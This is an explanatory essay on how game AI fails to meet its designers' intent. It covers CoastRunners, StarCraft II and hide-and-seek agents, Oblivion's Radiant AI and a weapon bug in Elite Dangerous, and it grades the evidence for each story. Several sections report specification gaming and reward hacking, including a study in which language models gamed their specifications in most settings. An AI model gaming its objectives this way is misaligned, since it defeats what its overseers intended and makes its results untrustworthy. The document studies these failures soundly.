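# Unintended strategies of AI in video games as evidence about specifying goals

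## How game characters are given goals and how those goals go wrong

Game AI is the part of a video game's software that controls the characters and opponents a player meets. These are called non-player characters, or NPCs, and include shopkeepers, enemy soldiers and rival drivers. Designers direct an NPC by writing down goals, rewards, rules and limits, which together make up its specification. A specification failure occurs when the program follows its specification but the result is not what the designers wanted. For example, townspeople in the role-playing game Oblivion broke quests while pursuing simple goals, and a racing agent trained for Gran Turismo found gaps in its collision rules.

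AI researchers collect such cases because the same difficulty can arise wherever people give a machine a goal, and games are a convenient place to observe it. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 surprises from machine learning, that games take few resources to simulate and often run faster than real time.

### Four ways of directing a character

In *Three States and a Plan*, an account of the AI in the shooter F.E.A.R., Orkin (2006) explains one method using a hungry character called Alma. She can order a pizza if she has the phone number, or bake a pie if she has a recipe. Her problem is simple enough to illustrate the other methods too.

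The oldest approach is a fixed script, usually a finite-state machine. The machine has a set of states, each with its own behaviour, and conditions for moving between them. O'Reilly's *Finite State Machines* uses the ghosts in Pac-Man as its example. They roam, chase or evade, and may switch from chasing to evading when the player eats a power pill. A scripted Alma would have an idle state, an ordering state, and a line of code that sends her to the phone once her hunger passes a threshold. If she has no number to dial, she stands at the phone until someone adds code for that case.

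Goals with rules are looser. Alma now has several goals (eat, sleep, work), each with its own instructions, and the most urgent one takes control. Orkin describes a failure in No One Lives Forever 2, which his studio, Monolith, built this way. Only the work goal recorded that a man was sitting at a desk, and every goal had to return its character to a default posture before another could start. So a man shot at his desk finished his work, stood up, pushed in his chair and then fell to the floor.

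For F.E.A.R., Monolith switched to planning, in which designers supply goals and actions and the program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Each action has preconditions, effects and a cost. In Orkin's example, ordering pizza has a cost of 2 and baking a pie has a cost of 8, so a character named Alma who can do either orders pizza. Orkin adds that if pizza also requires money, the plan may have to begin with a drive to the bank. Suppose that drive has a cost of 7. Ordering pizza then totals 7 + 2 = 9, so Alma bakes a pie if she has no money. This behavior follows from the action costs rather than from a rule someone wrote, and a designer who had not added them up might well mistake it for a fault.

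The actions missing from a character's planner also shape its behaviour. Orkin gave a soldier, an assassin and a rat the same two goals, patrolling and killing the enemy. The soldier fired, the assassin lunged from a wall, and the rat, which had no attacking action, only patrolled. Designers can impose a constraint, or limit on behaviour, by setting a hard rule, adding a penalty or, as with the rat, withholding an ability.

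The last method is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The designers write a reward function, the rule that turns each moment of behaviour into a number, but they don't tell Alma about objects such as telephones. Suppose the reward at each moment is the amount by which her hunger has just fallen, with rises ignored. If she eats once, taking her hunger from 10 to 0, she collects 10 points. If she eats five times, letting her hunger climb back to 10 before each meal, she collects 50 and spends much of the day hungry, so training would favour this second pattern. If rises in hunger counted as negative points, each climb would cancel the points from the meal before it, and she would gain nothing by repeating the cycle.

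According to the textbook *Artificial Intelligence and Games* (Yannakakis and Togelius, 2025), authored behaviour takes human ingenuity and time, planning needs a model that predicts what each action will do, and reinforcement learning needs training time. The more important difference for specification failures is that planning and learning are optimisers, which means they try many behaviours and keep those that score best. Like a script, an optimiser can go wrong in situations its author forgot, but it can also find behaviour the author never imagined.

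### Why an opponent should not simply win

An enemy that wins every time meets its in-game goal but spoils the game for the player. Dill (2013), in *What is Game AI?*, an introduction for working developers, argues that game AI exists to create an experience for the player, which could be fun, suspense, fear or a sense of power. Creating that experience is the NPC's player-facing objective, as distinct from its in-game goal.

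Dill's best illustration is the original Warcraft, a strategy game from 1994. The computer's side waited a fixed time and then created attackers just beyond the player's sight, without gathering resources or building an army. It stopped when the player's defences had nearly collapsed, and the player then defeated the remaining attackers and won. This is a useless way to beat the player, but it gave players of any skill a desperate battle and a narrow victory. The effect could wear off once players saw the trick because, as Dill remarks, nobody likes being patronised.

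Dill argues that it is hard to train a character directly on the player's enjoyment, because designers describe the experience they want in loose terms and nobody knows how to write "fun" or "cool attitude" as a function to maximise. A learned character is also harder for a designer to adjust by hand, and by 2013 very few games had used machine learning for their core AI. Developers instead run playtests, in which people or programs play the unfinished game, then correct the AI's worst problems and test again.

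Players tend to see more planning in game characters than the program contains. When a wall blocked the direct route to cover, soldiers in F.E.A.R. sometimes went round it and emerged at the player's side, which looked like deliberate flanking. The last survivor of a squad would call for reinforcements, and players assumed that the next enemies they met had come in response. Orkin's team had not programmed the soldiers to flank or given them a way to summon help. A player's report of what an NPC was trying to do is therefore weak evidence about what the program did.

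### Where unwanted behaviour comes from

The first source of these failures is a wrong objective. Designers often cannot reward what they care about, so they reward a measurable stand-in, or proxy. In the dungeon game NetHack, the aim is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and return to the surface. This happens so rarely that a learner rewarded only for doing it gets no usable signal, so researchers commonly use the game score instead. Dharna and colleagues report that in a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and killed monsters repeatedly. Agents in a research version of StarCraft II found almost exactly the same trick as Alma. Their designers rewarded them for damage to enemy units, including damage to shields, and some units' shields regenerate. The agents learned to let the shields recover so that they could shoot them down again.

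In other cases the goal is sound but a constraint is missing. Dharna and colleagues recount a 2020 hide-and-seek experiment in which two teams of agents learned in a physics simulator. Hiding was the right goal for the hiders, but the playing area had no boundary, so they learned to pick up a wall and run away behind it forever. The experimenters enclosed the area and added a penalty for leaving it.

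After that loophole was closed, agents in the same experiment exploited flaws in the game's physics, which are a third source of trouble. The goal was acceptable, but the simulator let agents apply force to themselves even when they weren't touching the ground, so seekers climbed onto boxes and rode them to the hiders' shelter. Hiders found an angle at which they could push a ramp through the boundary wall, out of the seekers' reach.

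Lastly, some failures are implementation bugs, where the program does not do what its designers wrote down and no optimiser is involved. If a programmer reverses a comparison, so that Alma phones for pizza only when she is full, her goal does not need to change.

Two questions separate the four:

1. Would the behaviour survive if every fault in the code, physics included, were gone? If so, the specification is to blame: a constraint is missing if one more limit would make the goal work as intended, and otherwise the objective is wrong.
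2. If it would not survive, did a learning or search process settle on it because it scored well? Yes means a flaw in the game world that an optimiser uses; no means an implementation bug.

The case of the man who tidied his chair before dying fails on the first question. The code had no bug, but the rule about default postures had no exception for dying. It is therefore an example of a missing constraint, and no optimiser was involved.

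Real cases do not always fit neatly into one category. In early StarCraft II experiments, some agents learned to run out of the zone where the training software controlled them. Control then passed to the game's built-in AI, which was competent enough to win the fights. The researchers changed the boundary logic so that the built-in AI could not take over. Dharna and colleagues observe that if the researchers had instead penalised the agents for leaving, the case would have counted as a faulty reward. The categories are most useful for deciding whether to change what the system is rewarded for or the world it acts in.

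Scoring well on a stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose is usually called specification gaming, or reward hacking. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as satisfying the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. The paper includes the exploitation of simulator bugs, because the designers had wrongly assumed the physics was sound. By this definition, box-surfing is specification gaming, but Alma with the reversed comparison is not.

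### The CoastRunners boat race

The standard example comes from *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, a December 2016 OpenAI blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. It describes an agent that OpenAI trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. People playing the game generally understand that the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. OpenAI used the score as the reward because it assumed the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race.

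The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each circuit to arrive just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Its score averaged 20 percent higher than human players' scores, and was higher than anyone could reach by completing the course normally.

The boat circled because the targets in the lagoon reappear. A boat that drives the course passes each target once or a few times and then finishes, while a boat in the lagoon can keep hitting targets indefinitely. Dharna and colleagues think that a slightly different layout, or a track with no lagoon, would probably not have produced the circling, and that nobody could therefore have judged the reward function without also studying the track. That is fair, but the case still belongs in the first category, because nothing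 in the code was broken and more points would not have brought the boat closer to winning.

Clark and Amodei do not report a fix in their post. They suggest letting the agent imitate human players, most of whom would try to finish the race, or having people judge its runs. They think a very small amount of such feedback might have been enough, but warn that these remedies may have their own shortcomings.

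*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a 2022 paper, proves that choosing a proxy more carefully cannot always rule the problem out. It calls a proxy unhackable if no change of behaviour that raises the proxy ever lowers the true reward. When all possible behaviours are allowed, including those that involve chance, a proxy can be unhackable only if either it or the true reward is constant, and a constant reward gives no guidance. However, useful pairs of a true reward and an unhackable proxy always exist when the set of behaviours is suitably restricted, for example to those without chance, and constraints are one way to restrict it.

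The CoastRunners example is now ten years old, and its agent belongs to an early generation of learning systems, but newer systems show the same kind of behaviour. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested language models in eight settings, most of them unrelated to programming, and every model gamed its specifications in most of the settings.

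### How good the evidence is

Stories of this kind spread easily, but some are more reliable than others. The best evidence is a first-hand technical account, in which people who built the system explain what they specified and what it did. Orkin's paper is one, and many others are postmortems, which are developers' accounts after release of what went right and wrong. The CoastRunners post is also a first-hand account, but a less detailed one. It gives one comparison with human players and doesn't give the number of runs or players.

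A first-hand anecdote comes from someone who was there, but outsiders can check little of it. One example is Mikayel Samvelyan's description of the regenerating shields, which he sent to Dharna and colleagues for their collection. The Warcraft story is roughly similar, since Dill confirmed it in conversation with Bob Fitch, who led AI work on Blizzard's strategy games. Such accounts are good evidence that something happened, but readers can learn little from them about how often it does. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions because they were striking. They also caution that an outcome that looks obvious afterwards may have surprised the people running the experiment.

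The weakest grade of evidence is a story retold without a source. In one famous AI story, an army neural network trained to detect tanks in photographs learned to detect the weather instead. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects decades of versions. In some the network separates sunny days from cloudy ones, in another it uses the angle of the shadows, and in another it picks up a difference in how two rolls of film were developed. The tanks also vary, from American and Russian tanks to tanks hidden in a forest or made of plywood. Years of searching turned up no original report, and the essay traces the story to a speculative question that Edward Fredkin probably asked at a conference in the 1960s.

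Later papers get details of the CoastRunners case wrong, even though it is well sourced. Dharna and colleagues introduce CoastRunners as an Atari game, although OpenAI's post shows a web game and doesn't mention Atari. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* describes the boat as collecting "powerups" rather than targets. Krakovna and colleagues describe the points for targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward that researchers add to help a learner along, but according to OpenAI they were the game's own score. This last error changes the lesson, because it implies that the researchers designed a bad hint. OpenAI instead used a measure that already worked for human players, who knew without being told that they were in a race.

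## Oblivion: characters that broke quests while pursuing simple goals

The Elder Scrolls IV: Oblivion is a role-playing game that Bethesda Game Studios released in 2006. Players roam a fantasy province and take on quests, many of which require a particular character to be alive and in the right place. A system that Bethesda called Radiant AI directs the province's NPCs, who number about a thousand.

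Some of the most repeated stories in game AI are about Oblivion's characters. In them, drug addicts murder their dealer, a gardener kills a colleague for a rake, and guards abandon a town to chase one of their own. The stories are mostly about test versions that few people outside Bethesda played. Outsiders can still check a good deal, because Bethesda gave players an editor that shows the characters' instructions in the finished game. *What was Radiant AI, anyway?*, a technical study from 2025, tested several of the stories against the released game.

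Bethesda wanted behaviour that nobody had to script. In its previous game, Morrowind, a villager called Fargoth sneaks about, takes a ring and hides it in a tree stump, and the designers needed a lot of scripting to make him do it well. Todd Howard, Oblivion's executive producer, explained in December 2004, in UESP's *Oblivion Fan Interview*, that the early goal for Radiant AI was to have that kind of thing just happen. (UESP is a fan-run reference site for the series.)

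### Packages, schedules and a number for honesty

Each character in Oblivion has an ordered list of packages. A package combines one type of behaviour, such as finding, eating, travelling or wandering, with a schedule, a location and any other conditions the designer sets. When a character needs something to do, the program checks the list from the top and picks the first package whose schedule and conditions fit, according to the Oblivion ConstructionSet Wiki's *AI Package*, part of a guide to the editor. Only one package runs at a time. Suppose an innkeeper's list puts lunch, from noon to one, above work, from eight to six. At noon both packages fit, and she eats because lunch is higher on the list. If work were listed first, she would never eat lunch, even with both packages unchanged.

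A Find package sends a character to a location, where the program lists suitable targets within a set radius, up to the number the designer asked for. The character then goes to each target and "activates" it, which for a loose object means picking it up. If the area holds too few targets, the character wanders nearby while the program rechecks from time to time, as the Oblivion ConstructionSet Wiki's *Find Package* describes. As a joke, Bethesda gave a character called M'aiq the Liar a package for finding 20 callipers, a useless object that the artists had scattered all over the game, and he races round the map looking for them.

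An Eat package needs an ingredient that restores fatigue. According to the Oblivion ConstructionSet Wiki's *Eat Package*, a character without one will try "buying, killing, stealing or finding it". If all of that fails, the character wanders and searches again later. The list doesn't exactly match the finished game, since the 2025 study found that characters cannot buy food at all. But the list includes killing, which matters for interpreting the stories, because a character who killed for food would not have invented that strategy.

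The study also found no real needs or planning behind the packages. The innkeeper eats lunch because her lunch package becomes valid at noon, not because she has grown hungrier through the morning. Radiant AI is therefore much closer to goals with rules than to the planner in F.E.A.R., and it contains no optimiser.

The Oblivion ConstructionSet Wiki's *AI Button* defines four numbers that adjust how a character carries out its packages. A character attacks someone when its disposition toward them, a measure of how much it likes them, is lower than its aggression. A character with an aggression of 5 or less never starts a fight but will join one to defend a member of its faction, and a character at zero won't fight even when attacked. Confidence determines whether a character stands its ground or flees, and energy affects how often and how fast it moves when wandering.

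Responsibility determines whether a character will commit crimes or report them. The guide is inconsistent about the cut-off for stealing, which is below 30 on the page that defines the numbers. The page on eating rules out theft and killing only above 30, except for animals and monsters, which may do either. The second version looks right, because a character called Shameer has a responsibility of exactly 30 and steals a co-worker's lunch in the released game, according to PC Gamer's *The king of Elder Scrolls meme videos wishes Bethesda still made NPCs like Oblivion's*.

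Radiant AI also had ordinary implementation bugs. If a designer schedules a package for a specific day from 6 p.m. to 2 a.m., it also runs during the first two hours of that day and on the following evening. The guide recommends splitting such packages at midnight.

### How looking for a shovel can end in a death

For example, a farmhand might have a responsibility of 20 and a package for finding one shovel. The numbers are illustrative, but the rules come from the guide.

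1. At eight in the morning the Find package becomes the first valid one on his list. The program searches the farmyard, and the only shovel in range belongs to a neighbour.
2. His responsibility is under the threshold, so he takes it. At 50 he would have left it alone, wandered about and looked again later.
3. The neighbour notices. Suppose the theft lowers her disposition toward him from 50 to 30. Her aggression is 40, so she now likes him less than her aggression requires for peace, and she attacks.
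4. His confidence is high, so he fights back. Friends who share a faction with either of them may join in.
5. One of them dies, and any quest that needed that person has lost a character.

Each setting looks harmless when a designer enters it. The trouble comes from combining them without checking whether a quest needs the neighbour alive. Finding a shovel is a fine goal for a farmhand, but it is missing that constraint.

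In the usual version of the rake story, one character had a rake and the goal of raking leaves, and another had a broom and the goal of sweeping paths. Testers swapped the tools, and one character killed the other to get the tool it needed. The game's rules could plausibly produce this, but the story is weak evidence because the usual version doesn't name the characters or the people who watched them.

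Gavin Carter, a producer on the game, told a less famous story that is better evidence. In an account in GameBanshee's *The Elder Scrolls IV*, Carter was working on a demonstration scene and accidentally changed a general package that set when people in a town went to find lunch. When he loaded the game, the whole town had gathered at one cheap tavern. It had enough food for only a few of them, and "one shifty character" began picking the others' pockets before they could eat.

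Carter saw this himself and explains the cause. The program carried out the altered package correctly, so the fault was in the specification. Nobody had to alter the thief. A character whose responsibility level permitted stealing could have eaten lunch without incident as long as there was enough food nearby. The edit created a food shortage, which led the character to use a permission it already had. A designer who checked that character alone in a well-stocked tavern would have found nothing wrong.

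### The dead drug merchant

The most famous story comes from Emil Pagliarulo, who designed the quests for the Dark Brotherhood, the game's guild of assassins. GamesBeat's *Dimming the Radiant AI in Oblivion* reproduces his account. In one of those quests, the player could meet a merchant who sold skooma, a drug. During testing, the merchant was dead by the time the player reached him. Characters from the local skooma den wanted the drug but had none, so they were killing him for his supply.

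Pagliarulo told this as a funny example of a wider problem, writing that sometimes "the AI is so goddamned smart and determined it screws up our quests". He compared it to playing The Sims, a game about running a household, with Sims who liked to murder and steal. Much of the result was funny and the designers enjoyed it, but they needed some control over their scenes, so they had toned down the characters' behaviour.

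His account is a first-hand anecdote. He identifies the quest and explains what the killers were after, but he gives no settings that an outsider could test. The word "smart" may also overstate what the addicts did. If killing was one of the listed ways to get an item, as it was for food according to the guide, they killed the merchant by working through a short list. A designer who had forgotten the list, or had never imagined it applied to a merchant, would still have been surprised.

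*What was Radiant AI, anyway?* concludes that the death cannot happen in the released game. The study and a discussion of it on the forum Hacker News describe three obstacles. First, skooma is a potion, while the Eat package looks for ingredients, so a character would need a separate instruction to seek it. A forum user who appears to be the study's author examined three characters who visit the den and found that none of them carries skooma or has a package for finding it. Second, shopkeepers keep their stock in hidden chests, so a dead merchant's body would not hold the goods. Third, the den's residents live in a locked cabin that players seldom enter, and the game simplifies characters who are far from the player. Before the release, Carter told the technology site Beyond3D that distant characters behave in less complex ways and update less often.

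Another commenter disputed the last of these points, since some of the den's customers live elsewhere and travel to it in the open. The commenter argued that the killing is still plausible for a version before release. Characters in a pre-release demonstration could drink potions, so a package for consuming skooma may once have existed. The program may also have treated a shop's stock as carried by the shopkeeper. In that case the addicts would have attacked even if they then found no skooma on the body, because the attack depends on where the program registers the skooma.

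This is speculation about code that nobody in the discussion had seen, but it shows that the study and Pagliarulo don't contradict each other. He described a test version and explained that Bethesda had since restrained the characters, while the study describes the game that resulted. Settling the matter would require the test version. Without it, his story is reasonable evidence that something of the kind happened, but not evidence about players' copies of the game.

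Two customers of the same den travel there from other cities each month, find the door locked, and stay outside drinking skooma, which anyone with the game can observe. Unless the player happens to unlock the door, they never reach the instruction that would send them home. The commenter who described this blamed a wrong faction setting, while the study's apparent author thought the characters lacked a key. The two also disagreed over whether these characters count as addicts, since videos show them drinking although they carry no skooma. On either explanation for the locked door, the developers told the characters to make the trip without giving them the access they needed to complete it.

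### The guard, the unicorn and the skull

In another story, a guard got hungry on duty and went into the forest to hunt. The other guards left to arrest him for deserting, and with no one watching them, the townspeople looted the shops. According to the 2025 study, this story was probably invented.

There are good reasons to doubt the story. A guard without real needs doesn't get hungry, and a program that does no planning won't work out that a forest contains meat. The ending is the least likely part, because it requires the townspeople to respond to the guards' absence. Responsibility, as the guide defines it, is a number a designer sets for each character, so a shopper with a responsibility of 60 doesn't become a looter because the street is empty. The story is probably so easy to believe because it describes how people might behave in a town without police.

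Bethesda gave a minotaur the job of guarding a unicorn, but because minotaurs are aggressive, it kept trying to kill the unicorn. The game simply compares a character's aggression with its disposition toward others, so a highly aggressive guard attacks anything it doesn't like enough, including whatever it is guarding. The designers stopped the attacks by putting the two in the same faction, which left the minotaur as dangerous to the player as before. Lowering its aggression instead would have made it less dangerous.

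The designers meant the unicorn always to be an opponent, but in *Tales from the Edge of Oblivion* (Porter, 2006), Bruce Nesmith, a senior designer on the game, describes another surprise from testing. If a player drew the minotaurs away and killed them without involving the unicorn, it stayed calm, and the player could ride it because the game treated it as a horse. Nesmith called this "a moment of inadvertent gameplay". The team fixed the earlier unintended behaviour because it spoiled a scene, but kept this one because they liked letting the player ride the unicorn.

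The Skull of Corruption is a magic staff that makes an evil copy of whoever it strikes. A tester dropped it on the ground to check its physics, and a nearby character picked it up and used it on the player, producing a duplicate that killed everyone in sight. The 2025 study confirms this story, though it sounds the most far-fetched of the set. A character only needs to pick up a loose weapon and use it. In the Oblivion ConstructionSet Wiki's *Talk:Find Package* (2006), players who experimented with Find packages disagreed about whether characters pick up items the player drops. One reported that characters ignore these items because they still count as the player's property, but two others saw characters pick them up, and one of those two wondered whether a patch had changed the rule.

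The first of those players also found that characters do not go through doors to find things. A character with a package for finding weapons, standing outside a blacksmith's shop, would search the street and never go in. The rules let characters cause plenty of trouble nearby but much less at a distance, which is some reason to doubt stories in which a character crosses town, enters a building and comes out with exactly what it wanted.

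### How Bethesda kept its quests working

The designers mostly adjusted problem cases one by one, as they did with the minotaur, but they also adopted some general limits. In answers to fans archived by UESP (2006), Bethesda's developers explained that adventurers, characters who explore dungeons and take what they find, do nothing unless the player is in the same part of the world. Otherwise, they said, adventurers might empty a dungeon before the player got there, which might be realistic but would not be fun. Characters essential to the main story also could not die.

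Bethesda also stopped characters from stealing from the player. Pete Hines, who handled the company's public relations and marketing, said players would take the thefts for a bug. A player who came home to find a sword missing would not have seen anyone take it, and games do lose items through real faults. The player might therefore blame a bug even if the thief had followed its instructions perfectly. Players of other games have likewise mistaken intended behaviour for broken behaviour.

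Howard had met the same difficulty in 2004. He said in the fan interview that the Fargoth experiment worked, but that a player who wasn't told what such a character was up to would never have noticed, "or it would have looked really odd". His team was by then trying to make the behaviour easier to perceive. One remedy was the quest compass, which points the player toward the next objective, so a character can keep its daily routine and the player can still find it. UESP's *Oblivion Fan Interview II* describes the compass as a "lifesaver" when the person a quest requires is roaming around town.

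Some players thought Bethesda had gone too far. The critic who reproduced Pagliarulo's story in GamesBeat had played for more than 200 hours and could recall only one unusual event, two archers fighting to the death in a forest. He found the characters in the released game wooden and asked why Bethesda had not at least included an option to restore the earlier settings. He guessed that most players hate it when things break, and that the studio would have lost sales and had to issue an expensive patch. He had no inside knowledge of the decision, but his guess fits what Hines and Pagliarulo said.

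Some games can give their characters more freedom than others. Commenters on Hacker News compared Oblivion with Dwarf Fortress, a colony simulation with no prewritten story, where the collapse of the whole settlement counts as part of the fun. One recalled a version in which cats walked through spilled drink in the taverns, licked themselves clean, and died of alcohol poisoning. The developers fixed that, but players still tell the story fondly, and no quest had depended on the cats. Oblivion had hundreds of scenes that depended on a particular character being alive, in towns that one commenter estimated had about twenty people. The same commenter pointed out that real people would avoid most of these fights and would have relatives to take over the shop.

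### Fewer schedules in later games

Bethesda kept the name Radiant AI for its later games but reduced the freedom that had caused trouble. Skyrim, the next Elder Scrolls game, has no working version of the responsibility setting, the number that had separated thieves from honest townspeople. The GECK Wiki's *AI Data Tab*, a guide to the editor for the earlier Fallout 3 (2008), already marks responsibility as "Not used". The 2025 study found that packages with a schedule fell from about half of all packages in Oblivion to about 6 percent in Starfield, Bethesda's 2023 space game.

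Nesmith, lead designer on Skyrim, argues in FRVR's *Elder Scrolls designer explains that Radiant AI is an “enormous” investment* (2025) that the system was smoother and more widespread in Skyrim, and that people noticed it in Oblivion because it was quirky. In Skyrim, he says, if someone kills a character, a relative may take over that character's role or finish the quest. If the player drops an item, bystanders may fight over it, ask to keep it or sell it to a shop. Enemies sometimes ran to the treasure chest the player hoped to open, took out a better weapon and attacked with it.

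Much of Skyrim's Radiant AI is a different kind of system under the same name. PC Gamer's *Skyrim's version of Radiant AI was developed from a drawing Todd Howard made on a napkin* reports Nesmith's account of the change, in which the game tracks what the player does and starts small quests in response. An Oblivion character steals lunch whether or not the player has done anything, but a Skyrim bystander who asks about a dropped sword is reacting to the player, who is therefore there to see it. That addresses Howard's old complaint that nobody would notice. Howard still had to restrain the early plans, and according to Nesmith he asked, "Do you have any ideas that don't involve murder". Letting a relative inherit a quest is a particularly sensible repair, because the quest survives the character's death. Bethesda could have gone further in that direction. Commenters on Hacker News mention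 games, including Divinity: Original Sin, that a player can finish after killing nearly everyone.

Characters in the later games were therefore less independent in one respect and more responsive in another. The drop from half to 6 percent does not directly measure either change, because both figures are shares of all packages. If designers write many more packages for fights and staged scenes, the share with a schedule falls even when just as many characters keep regular hours. Starfield also has a great deal of procedurally generated territory, which the program assembles from prepared parts, and FRVR thinks this makes the old system harder to notice there.

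The wish for control is only one possible reason for the decline. Another is cost. Nesmith thinks other studios have not copied Radiant AI because the investment is "enormous", and Bethesda needed several games to get it right. A third possible reason is performance. Carter described simplifying distant characters before Oblivion was finished, and a Hacker News commenter noted that a town that is always active has to keep its objects and paths in memory and share a small slice of processor time every frame. Howard also mentioned storage, remarking in 2004 that a studio cannot always display, "or even store", a city as large as the fiction describes.

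These pressures can explain why a studio would simulate fewer people, or simulate them less often. They don't explain the loss of the responsibility attribute well, because storing one number per character takes almost no space and comparing it with 30 takes almost no time. Testing is a better explanation, because every character able to steal or kill adds combinations that somebody has to try before release. In a game built on quests, the independent behaviour probably wasn't worth the extra testing, since players seldom saw it when it went well but noticed it when a character they needed was dead.

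## Elite Dangerous: impossible weapons caused by a programming bug

A programming mistake created superweapons in Elite Dangerous, a multiplayer space game by Frontier Developments. In June 2016 several news sites wrongly reported that the game's AI had invented them. The programmer who made the mistake explained it publicly.

### What players met

On 26 May 2016 Frontier released version 2.1 of the game, The Engineers. The update let players modify ship parts, including guns, and NPC ships could carry modified weapons too. Frontier also improved the NPC pilots. Before the release, a developer who signed as Michael wrote that high-ranked pilots would save their missiles until a target's shields were down, flee to recharge their own shields, and make fewer deliberate mistakes than the low ranks.

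Players then met ships whose firepower could not be explained by good piloting. They discussed these encounters in *2.1 Discussion on AI weapon spam "rate of fire" bug*, a thread on Frontier's forum. One player described an NPC that fired five to seven balls of plasma at once in a shotgun-like spread. Another, who was happy to fire two plasma shots in five seconds, had watched a video of an NPC firing about 50 in that time. A third lost a large warship and 22 million credits of in-game money after the ship's hull fell from 100 percent to 36 percent in two seconds.

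NPCs were also starting more fights by pulling players out of fast travel. According to Eurogamer's *Elite* (2016), many players, including experienced ones, no longer dared to fly anything but a combat ship or a very fast one.

On 31 May Frontier removed almost all the new upgrades from NPC ships. It could do this on its own servers, without waiting for players to download a patch. It also opened two forum threads to collect evidence, one on "bugged weapons" and one on unprovoked attacks.

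### An AI that "found an opportunity"

Zac Antonaci, Frontier's head of community management, attributed the weapons in Frontier's *NPC AI update* to a networking fault that had "allowed the NPC AI to merge weapon stats and abilities". The results included a railgun with the fire rate of a pulse laser.

Much of the press focused on jokes about AI inventing weapons rather than on the networking fault. Kotaku UK's *Elite's AI Created Super Weapons and Started Hunting Players. Skynet is Here* (2016) said the AI was "crafting super weapons that the designers had never intended". PC Gamer's *Elite Dangerous patch stops AI developing WMDs* described it as "building entirely new WMDs". Futurism's *Is Skynet Real?* said the AI "found an opportunity to create super-weapons for itself". Futurism later added a correction clarifying that Frontier had programmed these ships to attack players, but kept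 the sentence about the opportunity.

Antonaci's wording invited some of this, because saying that a fault "allowed" an AI to merge weapons makes it sound as if the AI wanted to. A better explanation was available before Kotaku UK's story appeared on 3 June. Mark Allen, the Frontier programmer who traced the bug, had described it on the forum by 1 June, the date on a copy in the player site thread *Adjustment to NPC weapon configuration* (2016). Massively OP's *Elite* (2016) did link to a technical breakdown and summarised the problem as modifications fetching the wrong data.

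### How a railgun fired twelve shots

Allen's post in the "rate of fire" thread begins by explaining how the game stores weapons. Each weapon has a block of 40 to 50 values, from obvious ones like range and rate of fire to obscure ones like how quickly a beam fades after the pilot releases the trigger. The weapon also keeps a cached pointer, which is the stored memory address of its block.

Before version 2.1, the pointer always led to data that the game had loaded from its files. To support modified weapons, Allen changed the pointer so that it could also lead to a block of data that the game had built from a standard weapon plus a set of modifications. The rest of the code could read both kinds of data in the same way.

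In multiplayer, one player's machine controls a given NPC, and if that player moves out of range, another player's machine takes over. A particular sequence of events during this handover, combined with some performance shortcuts and Allen's misunderstanding of a networking function, could leave the pointer leading to the wrong place, which programmers call a dangling pointer. Allen was surprised that it always led to the valid data of some weapon.

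In his main example, a railgun ends up pointing at the data of a slugshot, a shotgun-like weapon. The game then used two sets of data for one gun:

| What the game worked out | Whose data it used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| When to fire, and the ammunition, power and heat involved | Slugshot | The costs of a slugshot |
| How many shots to fire | Slugshot | 12 |
| What kind of shot to fire | Railgun | 12 railgun shots |

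On some machines the extra shots were only a visual effect, but more rarely they did real damage. While testing, Allen also saw cannons firing as fast as multi-cannons, and a huge plasma accelerator that fired on every frame because the game treated it as a beam laser. At 60 frames a second, that would be 60 shots a second.

His account also explains why NPCs could fire so many plasma shots without draining their power or overheating their ships. The game gave the hybrid weapons the heat and power use of the other weapon. One player in the thread had noticed this and guessed that NPCs used a separate, more generous set of weapon data, but NPCs and players used the same data in the same way.

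Players' own ships never produced hybrids because control of them never passed to another machine. Allen explained that players could not move out of range of their own ships.

Allen's account is strong evidence by the standards of such stories. He wrote the faulty code, took part of the blame and reproduced the hybrid weapons. He left out some of the networking details, and outsiders cannot inspect the code, but his explanation fits what players had seen, including the missing heat.

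### Why this was a bug and not a strategy

This case is an implementation bug under the test that separates bugs from specification failures, because repairing the pointer removes the weapons and no learning or search process had settled on them. The weapon combinations depended on where the pointer happened to land, not on any choice by the NPC pilots.

The hybrids looked designed partly because people mostly noticed the powerful ones. Allen thought the bug could combine almost any two weapons, and Antonaci called the results only "sometimes devastating". A beam laser with the firing rate of a plasma accelerator would presumably have been feeble, but a player who beat an opponent armed with one had no reason to post a video of it. Players' reports therefore filtered out weak combinations, much as an optimiser would have.

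Kotaku UK also counted crafting among the AI's new abilities. According to Frontier's notes for a later patch, Frontier assigned modifications by rank, with the two top ranks guaranteed to have them and the lower ranks guaranteed to have none. The forum user AsRock copied these notes in *Elite*, a thread on the hardware site TechPowerUp.

Some of the other complaints were about the specification. Frontier wanted fights that were exciting but not so hard that they spoiled the game, and it admitted it had missed that balance, "either because of bugs or a number of other reasons". An AI pilot that is too good for most players, or that attacks too often, may be doing what the designers specified. Players could not easily tell a badly specified pilot from the bug, since both ended with a destroyed ship. Removing the upgrades let Frontier judge the pilots separately from the bug.

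Even then, the two kinds of fault were mixed together. The later patch fixed a bug that gave low-ranked NPCs too tight a turning circle, although players' earlier complaints that pirates turned impossibly fast sound like complaints about difficulty.

### Checks that passed

Programmers write sanity checks to catch impossible states, such as missing data or a value outside its permitted range. Most dangling pointers point to meaningless data, which either fails a check or crashes the game. This one pointed to a complete and correct description of a weapon, so Allen's checks didn't catch the error. Another programmer in the same thread said this is why programmers usually prefer a crash to a program that keeps running after an error.

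A check that the borrowed values belonged to this gun could have caught the bug. Checking the values themselves more strictly would not have helped, because they were valid for a slugshot. A limit on the resulting damage could also have worked. Suppose a railgun shot does 40 damage (an invented figure) and a slugshot fires 12 rounds. Each number is reasonable by itself, but together they give 40 × 12 = 480 damage per trigger pull. A limit of 100 would have flagged the hybrid, whatever its cause. Oblivion's designers had a similar problem with settings that were harmless individually, although in that case the program was following its instructions.

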